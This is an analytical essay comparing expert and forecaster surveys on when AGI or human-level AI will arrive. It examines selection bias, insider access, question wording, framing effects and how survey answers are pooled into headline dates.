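If the first stage of the argument holds, ESPAI's respondents are a selected group too. Their dates would look late only in comparison with those of people who had been selected a second time, and a well-informed outsider would give a date later than 2042. AI Impacts also runs ESPAI, so it is in effect warning readers about its own respondents. Sarma and colleagues list the same problem among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

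The evidence for this first stage is poor. In the MIRI dataset, it consists of six "others" whose median prediction was 2101, and they chose to comment on AI, so they are not a sample of the public. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers.

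Toby Walsh's survey is evidence against the selection argument, because readers of the poker article expected HLMI more than twenty years before the experts did. A defender of the argument can reply that those readers also selected themselves, by clicking on a story about a machine beating professionals and then answering questions about it. That reply is fair, but it also shows how easily the argument can be adjusted to fit any result. LEAP's superforecasters are a better group of outsiders for testing the argument, because the organisers chose them for accuracy on other subjects. Their median for AGI is three years earlier than that of LEAP's experts.

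There is decent evidence that people who work on AGI give earlier dates than other AI researchers, but little evidence that AI researchers give earlier dates than everyone else. There is therefore little reason to move ESPAI's date later to correct for selection.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety clearly drew on a preselected group, since its respondents were attending an invitation-only summit on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. The organisers acknowledged that publishing only the 59 sets of answers that people agreed to share added more sampling bias.

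The survey's definition of AGI, like that of HLMI, concerned what machines could do, not whether anyone adopted them. Its threshold of 90% of jobs is a little lower than HLMI's but still includes a lot of physical work. Some respondents said that including physical work made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

The median answer was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. Among the respondents, 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least that chance by the end of 2035. The 48 people who also answered an optional question about when AGI would have a 25% chance of arriving gave a median of 2030.

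After the results came out, a commenter noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as a pressing problem, and so less likely to become leaders in it. The commenter added that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

Another critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which the critic put at perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and had then given them essays from that cluster to read before polling them. The person who reported the results accepted the first objection as fair, since the event was about existential risk. This person disputed the second, replying that many people had probably answered before reading the essays and had thought about the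 questions long before that, but admitted to not having full data. The exchange was mainly about which risks deserve more money, and only indirectly about dates.

The commenter's objection depends on a link between when people expect AGI and how concerned they are about it. That link was weak in the survey, where respondents who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher odds of catastrophe, with a correlation of −0.25 between the date and the risk. The link is probably stronger among people in general. Hardly anyone at the summit both expected AGI late and had little concern about it, and leaving such people out makes the correlation look much weaker.

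The spread of the answers allows a rough test of the entry model. Suppose the safety leaders came from a population with ESPAI's median of 2042, which was 16 years away when they answered, and a log-spread of 0.8. If the third of that population with the earliest dates had joined at four times the rate of the rest, about 12 of the 59 leaders should have given dates after 2045, but none did. Either people with late dates were much less likely to join than this model assumes, or something else made the latest answers earlier, which could be better information or years of talking to each other.

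### What happens after people join

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured both the views people brought to a talk and how the talk changed them, though they asked about risk and not about dates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physicist there, put counterarguments to him. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in matching questionnaires before and after.

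Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in the 2023 ESPAI round. The comparison is loose, because the Harvard attendees were asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Attendees who had heard little about the subject arrived with much the same estimates as those who knew it well, so knowledge of the arguments doesn't explain why this audience was so worried. People who were already worried were probably more likely to spend an evening on a book with that title.

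The talk then moved the newcomers further. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have affected the answers, even though the poll was anonymous.

People who work in AI safety or at a frontier company hear such arguments from colleagues for years. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter for anyone who counts heads. If n people make errors of similar size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

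n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 59 people and a correlation of just 0.2, that is about five. Nobody has measured the real correlation among safety leaders, but they read the same essays and many of them know each other, so it is unlikely to be zero. The formula applies equally to ESPAI's respondents, who also share teachers, journals and conferences.

Money may add to the pressure, since an employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors believe that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues worry that people with stakes in AI could trade in prediction markets to move the price, and so influence the public story about timelines. Questions that won't be settled for decades attract few traders, which makes their prices easier to move. But expecting AGI soon can also lead people to acquire these stakes, because it gives them a good reason to buy the shares or take the job. A correlation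 between stakes and early dates, if someone found one, would therefore not show that the stakes had changed anybody's mind.

According to Sarma and colleagues, early forecasts also attract funding and talent. The talent presumably consists mostly of people who found the forecasts convincing, so self-selection gets stronger as a group becomes known for its dates. But the added money and people may also speed up the work, which would make an early forecast partly come true. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers turned that observation into a schedule because they expected their rivals to keep to it. A group formed through self-selection could therefore still turn out to be right.

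### Publicity for early dates

Publication is another source of selection bias, since readers mostly see forecasts that somebody chose to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, though this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years also has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it.

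The way people collect predictions can add to the effect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. The original MIRI collection included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". Careful editing can fix that, but some predictions are never written down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest may have no reason to.

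To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three of the surveys gave later medians than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. Overall, AI Impacts estimated that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. The estimate is very rough, partly because it counted one set of interviews both as surveys and as statements.

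In these comparisons, public dates tended to be earlier than confidential ones. If AI researchers mostly held back in public for fear of looking foolish, their public dates should be later. Researchers may still be reticent, however, because the most reticent would have made no public prediction and so would be missing from the collection, which would make the published dates earlier overall.

Publicity helps most to explain the early dates from the heads of AI companies and the AI Futures Project, which are known because they chose to announce them. It explains less about the AI Digest panel and the safety leaders, who only had to fill in a questionnaire, so their early dates need some other explanation.

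## The case that people near the frontier know more

The people who give early dates may be better informed. Someone at a leading AI company can see new models before the public does and work with the best systems all day. A professional forecaster can spend months on a question that survey respondents answer in minutes. These advantages don't always go together. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have spent that kind of time but don't work at an AI company, while an engineer at such a company may never have worked out a forecast.

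### What insiders see first

AI companies use new models themselves before selling them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, according to an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project. For those six weeks, its staff could watch the model work, while most published researchers had to guess at its abilities.

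Internal measurements can stay private for longer. Anthropic's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began working more hours than its employees in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By August the agents were working about six times as many hours as the staff who directed them, and 19 times as many in research. Anthropic didn't publish these figures until the autumn.

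Anthropic reported these figures itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hours are also a poor measure of how much research AI does, since ten agents can spend all night on a fault that an engineer would fix in a morning. Anthropic's figures for output are more modest. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold and deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold.

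Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years and now works at Anthropic, guessed in October 2026 that only about 5,000 people could use the strongest internal systems. He put the number who use frontier-grade models professionally for programming and mathematics at 20 million, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*. Most of ESPAI's respondents probably belong to the larger group, so they have experience with good models.

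Karpathy also gave two explanations that don't involve secrets, according to Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告*. One is that people who only ask small questions never find out what a model can do. The other is that models are much better at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training, than at everyday advice.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

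The two groups agreed much more about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each thought that existing systems could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access can't fully explain the gap, because it should also have changed the staff's view of existing systems.

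People who have seen several models released may know more about the speed of progress than people who know only the latest one, and the public may overrate systems it seldom uses. Still, most staff did not think that existing systems could do the work of a professional scientist, so they were predicting further progress rather than reporting something they had already seen.

They also disagreed with one another. Only 58% expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a share that the blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought far too low. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic's staff work for a company whose value depends on such expectations, and because the public is a poor proxy for the researchers who answer ESPAI.

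### What daily use can change

Karpathy's change of mind shows how much a person can learn without secret access. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents still lacked basic abilities, such as remembering what someone had told them, and that fixing this would take "about a decade". That November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December he was leaving about 80% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

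Karpathy was using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which anybody could buy. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he didn't join the company until the following May. But his new opinion was about programming, and he didn't give a new date for AGI.

Keeping up matters because a forecast can go out of date quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

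The Anthropic surveys suggest that using AI explains some of the difference in expectations. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, the share was 96%. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to use it, so the difference between users and non-users may not come from experience with it.

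### How the AI Futures Project reaches its dates

An ESPAI respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and the HLMI question is only part of it. The AI Futures Project divides the problem into parts, publishes an estimate for each, and combines them in a computer model.

Their first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Since August 2026 they have estimated its arrival in three ways.

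One forecasting method uses task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete reliably. Forecasters extend the trend in this length until it reaches the level they think an automated coder would need, though they admit that nobody knows what that level is. In April 2026, after being impressed by a new Claude model, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years of human work to one, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He thought that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four months, so this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

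Another method uses revenue. The leading developer's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The method extends that relationship and uses a guess of how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

They give most weight to coding speed-up. If AI makes engineers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1. Suppose this gain doubles every D months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U. The waiting time in months is then

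t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the result changes if the first two estimates are wrong.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Wait for a speed-up of 20 | Arrival of an automated coder |
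|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.04 | 10 months | 89 months | Early 2034 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. It includes an adjustment for Mythos Preview being ahead of the long-term trend. The comparison is rough because the first survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the two speed-up figures are different kinds of average. Kokotajlo thinks the staff probably overestimate their speed-up. His rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study. METR thought this result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

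Even the last row gives a date eight years before ESPAI's 2042. But the dates in the table are for an automated coder, and someone could accept every number there and still expect HLMI to come much later.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring because he hadn't calculated the results before choosing his estimates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs to every method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

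They also adjust the results by judgement. One author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Critics can see and dispute these choices, which is an advantage over a survey answer.

The table below shows Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row subtracts the roughly 1.5-year shift the authors reported that month.

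| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 both men moved their dates later, Lifland partly because of corrections to the model, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. In August 2026 the authors said that their dates had become slightly earlier again. They have moved their dates in both directions, which suggests that they respond to evidence, but they haven't reached a stable answer or agreed on one. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and work together, yet their medians are still about four years apart.

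Most of the evidence behind the April revision was public, including METR's measurements and the growing use of coding agents. Researchers at AI companies had also told the authors, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming even sooner than the authors thought. The authors gave these views only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

### Why a lead of a few months isn't enough

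Suppose two people forecast by extending the same trend, but one of them sees every new model six weeks before the other. If the latest model is on the trend, both give the same date. If it is four months ahead of the trend, the insider moves their date four months earlier, and the outsider does the same six weeks later. Neither case produces a gap close to the twelve years between the AI Digest panel's date and that of ESPAI's respondents in the winter of 2024–25.

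Insiders would have to know something about the years ahead to justify a gap that large. Progress would have to be 3.4 times as fast as the researchers assumed, or the remaining distance less than a third as long, for HLMI to arrive in the panel's 5 years instead of the researchers' 17.

Insiders could have evidence that outsiders lack. Small experiments can indicate how well a larger model will perform, and managers know how much computing power they have ordered. A team may have solved a problem that outsiders think will take a decade, such as how to make a model keep learning after training. A company can also measure whether AI is speeding up its own research. If it is, the faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further.

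However, most secrets of this kind don't last. Companies have probably released or described much of what their staff knew in the winter of 2024–25. If outsiders gave later dates only because they lacked that information, their dates should have moved close to the insiders' by now. Yet LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 in April and May 2026, after Mythos Preview came out.

### Insiders disagree too

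Company insiders have made some of the public forecasts with the earliest dates. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a better than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He said he based this on publicly available information, so it is hard to treat the forecast as a hint about secret results. In October of that year, he said in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that the world was in the early stages of the singularity, a period of runaway AI progress, and acknowledged that he was helping to cause it.

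Some people who follow the companies closely don't accept such forecasts. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%.

The clearest counterexample is Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, close to ESPAI's date for HLMI, though the two terms may not mean quite the same thing. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over all AI research in 2027. If access made people's dates earlier, Erdil should have had the earlier date, since he works at a frontier company and Kokotajlo no longer does.

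Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ways to get far more out of a fixed amount of computing power, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Erdil didn't think the existing evidence justified high confidence. Internal measurements can show that such a loop has begun, but not how far it will go before easy improvements run out.

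Karpathy's estimate of a decade is also evidence against a simple link between experience and early dates. Karpathy, who left OpenAI in early 2024, said in October 2025 that his timeline was five to ten times as long as many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025). He extrapolated from his own years in the field, without an elaborate model, and said that averaging it all out "just feels like a decade to me", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away*. He may have learned from experience which problems remained without learning to predict how long they would take, which is a separate skill.

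Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that large language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, someone who has watched those models improve every month could still predict AGI far too early.

### Telling knowledge from selection

People near the frontier would give earlier dates if they knew more, but also if people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to take jobs there. Kokotajlo's career can fit both explanations. His forecasts from 2018 imply a median of around 2070. By November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. His median for AGI was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it dropped to 2027 after he joined.

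The earliest figure is the AI Futures Project's rough reconstruction, but about forty years of the change in his forecast came before he joined OpenAI and only two came after. OpenAI therefore hired someone who already expected AGI soon. He could have reached his early date by studying public evidence, so it wasn't necessarily a result of temperament.

In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, partly because he discounted the early dates of people in AI safety as a product of selection. By mid-2024 it was 2035. He has partly forgotten why he last moved it, from 2038, but thinks one reason was spending time around people with earlier dates. He may have learned something from them or just got used to their views.

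Researchers could learn more by following the same people before and after they join an AI company. They would need a comparison group, because dates also change among people who don't change jobs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes how many experts' dates moved later in 2025 and how opinion swung back soon afterwards. The effect of joining would be

(joiners' date after − joiners' date before) − (others' date after − others' date before).

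Someone who joined a frontier lab in January 2026 and by April gave an AGI date 1.5 years earlier than before would have changed their forecast no more than Kokotajlo and Lifland, who did not change jobs. A good comparison group would be people who turned down an offer from a lab, since they were probably similar to the joiners beforehand.

Even a clear effect might come from new colleagues or company shares rather than better information. To rule out both, a company could lend an unreleased model to a random half of a group of academic volunteers, then ask all of them six weeks later when they expect AGI. If those given the model gave earlier dates, access would be the likely cause, and the difference should shrink once the others had used the model too.

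Testing whether extra time changes people's forecasts would require a separate experiment. ESPAI's organisers could pay a random half of their respondents to work on their forecasts for a week. If that half gave much the same dates as the half who spent 15 minutes, extra time would not explain why forecasters give earlier dates than researchers.

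## The case that the questions differ more than the people

According to Portfolio, researchers in the December 2024 round of ESPAI put HLMI at 2042 and full automation of labour (FAOL) at 2098. Those two dates from one population are 56 years apart, whereas the researchers' date for HLMI and the safety leaders' date for AGI are only nine years apart. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, a gap between groups that answered different questions may have little to do with the people in them.

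### Tasks and occupations

HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues make this argument and call the gap between the task and occupation forecasts surprising, but it has appeared in every round of the survey.

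| ESPAI round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022, but it has grown relative to the expected wait for HLMI. Respondents put FAOL less than three times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and about four times as far away in 2024.

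The survey assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the two groups should have been equally cautious, self-selected and well informed. Differences in these respects therefore can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 2024 round. One possible explanation is that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), allows a rough check. With the original method, HLMI reaches an 80% chance in 2110, the same year FAOL reaches 50%. (His FAOL date is six years earlier than the published one.) If the two events were the same and this assumption explained the whole gap, researchers would have to give a 37.5% chance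 (1 − 0.5/0.8) to a disruption that stops progress for good. Few are likely to be that pessimistic, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The order of the questions may better explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. FAOL respondents first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and dated that too, before giving a date for all jobs. Someone who has just put a very hard job 80 years away can't consistently give an earlier date for every job. The HLMI respondents didn't do this exercise and may have pictured more ordinary tasks.

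Results from the 2016 round also suggest that respondents think differently about occupations. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) grouped the forecasts by where respondents took their first degree. Respondents educated in Europe thought it would take 80 years to automate the job of AI researcher, compared with 109 years for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America. Yet the whole sample put HLMI only 45 years away, and machines that did every task better than people would also do AI research better. Respondents educated in Asia also put the automation of AI researchers about five years after the automation of all jobs. Many people seem to have had no settled date in mind.

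In 2023 the organisers also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it and extrapolating that rate of progress. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI date, although progress in one area may be a poor guide to the whole field.

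Other writers prefer the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date, and the other 13 gave neither. Readers who hear that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s are therefore getting the earlier of two answers. If writers had chosen the FAOL date, the gap between researchers and safety leaders would look about seven times as wide.

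### Asking for a year or for a chance

Half of ESPAI's respondents see set probabilities and give the year by which an event is that likely to have happened (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half see set years and give the probability that the event will have happened by each one (the fixed-years framing). A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way.

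In 2016, respondents asked for the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer 40 years away. But other respondents, asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median answer of 30%. The median answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same discrepancy in 2023.

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
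| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Half the sample put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, and the other half put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues found a similar ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with 17 years for the people asked for years and 34 for those asked for probabilities. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

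People who name a year may start from today and count forward until the date feels far enough away, while people who give a probability may start from a low number and raise it too little. Either habit would produce the pattern, and the survey can't show which one is the mistake. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two.

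That average makes ESPAI harder to compare with other surveys. The safety leaders were asked only for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, so they should be compared with the half of ESPAI respondents who also named years. In 2023 the median respondent in that half gave 2043 and the half's averaged curve gave 2040, while the headline date was 2047. The headline was therefore four to seven years later than it would have been if everyone had named a year. If that difference shrank in proportion to the time left until the forecast date, it was about three to five years in 2024, or a third to a half of the gap between researchers and safety leaders.

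This correction makes the groups more comparable, but the earlier date may still be wrong. If the fixed-years framing produces better forecasts, the safety leaders' 2033 is too early, and they would probably have given a later date if the organisers had asked them for the chance of AGI by given years.

### What each survey counts as AGI

The surveys also set different targets.

| Survey | What machines must do | Other requirements |
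|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Must be feasible, assuming that science continues |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Must be feasible |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | Must be feasible |
| LEAP | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Must be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree |
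| Metaculus | Meet the website's own criteria | Must be clear enough to settle the question |
| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person | None |

The safety leaders' target is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. LEAP's target is difficult to rank against HLMI because it excludes physical work but sets a high standard of performance. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also gives a different definition, which requires AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

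The safety leaders' question is about jobs, so in that respect it is closer to FAOL than to HLMI. The researchers' date is 65 years later than the safety leaders' if we use FAOL, compared with nine years if we use HLMI. Asking about jobs can't be enough on its own to produce very late dates, since the safety leaders were asked about jobs and still said 2033. But they didn't first have to say when the hardest job they could think of would be automated, and they could ignore the last tenth of jobs.

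That last tenth could add decades to a forecast. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations, the median one becomes automatable in 10 years, and the waiting times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Machines could then do 90% of occupations within 10 × e^(0.5 × 1.28), or about 19 years. The last occupation would take about 50 years, because the slowest of 1,000 is expected to fall roughly 3.2 standard deviations above the middle. Two people who agreed about every job could therefore give dates 31 years apart if one dated 90% of jobs and the other dated all of them. However, HLMI also covers every task, and researchers put it at 2042. Nobody has asked ESPAI's respondents about 90% of jobs, so it isn't clear which of their dates to compare with 2033.

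An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used an even looser target. In 2012 and 2013, it asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2040–2050. ESPAI's founders adapted that definition to make it more demanding, and noted that looser versions should bring earlier dates. Their first round gave a later date, 2061, which is consistent with that, although they also surveyed different people.

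When two surveys use nearly the same question, different groups can give similar dates. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey asked AI and robotics experts a question almost identical to ESPAI's, and the two groups gave medians of 2061 and 2065. Grace and colleagues report a comparable median of 2057 from ESPAI's 2016 round. But wording is not the only thing that can move a date by decades. In the same ESPAI round, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those educated in North America in 74, although they answered identical questions.

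The Cybernews poll, taken from 1 to 9 October 2026, had the least demanding definition of AGI, and it is the only one of these surveys in which a sizeable share of respondents, 22.3%, said that AGI already exists. It would be hard to argue that HLMI already exists, because it would have to outdo surgeons and electricians. The target also mattered within the poll. Only 5.9% of the same respondents said that superintelligence exists, meaning AI that would greatly surpass the best human experts in many fields.

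Another answer in the poll casts doubt on how firmly people held these views. According to Playtech, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought that it already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views. Some may expect a breakthrough soon, and others may have used different definitions of AGI for the two questions. It is unclear how Cybernews recruited its 103 respondents, so the poll is better evidence of loose definitions than of what researchers generally believe.

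### Predicting what a panel will agree on

LEAP's date of 2050 is the year when the median expert expects most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100.

The assumption makes the date earlier, because it removes every future in which agreement comes after 2100 or never. If F(t) is the overall probability that a person gives to the event by year t, and p is the probability they give it by 2100, the conditional median is the year in which

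F(t) = p / 2.

An ordinary median is the year in which the overall probability, F(t), reaches 50%. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving, the conditional median is the year in which F(t) reaches only 40%.

With LEAP's condition, the researchers' date in ESPAI's 2023 survey would have been about five years earlier, even if their beliefs were exactly the same. Adamczewski's figures for the original method put HLMI at 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, so its chance by 2100 was a little under 80%. Half of that is about 40%, which linear interpolation places at about 2042. Removing the condition from LEAP's date moves it from 2050 to about 2057. The condition therefore makes the difference between LEAP's experts and ESPAI's respondents look smaller than it is.

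Having to predict other panellists' judgments probably makes LEAP's date later. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks most colleagues will take three years to accept it, should answer 2048. Even someone who thinks AGI already exists, as nearly a quarter of the Cybernews respondents did, would have to name a future year if most of the panel disagreed. The effect could also make the date earlier, since a panellist with strict standards might expect colleagues to declare AGI too soon. But a delay in recognition can't easily explain the gap between LEAP's 2057 and ESPAI's 2042, because panellists would have to expect that delay to last about 15 years.

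Predictions about a panel are also easy to misread, as a dispute in 2025 showed. In LEAP's first wave, panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

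A critic objected that a share of the vote isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win. An expert who answered 23% might have been certain that 23 in every 100 panellists would choose the rapid scenario, and so thought it almost sure to lose. Another might have given the same answer because he saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and otherwise expected no votes for it. The scenario also only had to match reality better than the other two, so it could win without coming true in full.

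The institute reworded its report. The objection about vote shares doesn't apply to LEAP's 2026 question about AGI, because panellists gave the probability of a majority directly. But 2050 is still a forecast of when the panel will agree, so quoting it as the year experts expect AGI repeats part of the mistake.

### How many answers become one date

ESPAI's headline date also depends on how the analysts process the answers. They fit a curve to each respondent's three points and then pool the curves. Adamczewski changed these steps one at a time to see how much each change moved the date.

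The choice of curve mattered little. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. In one case, the respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he replaced them with flexible curves that match every point, the pooled result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

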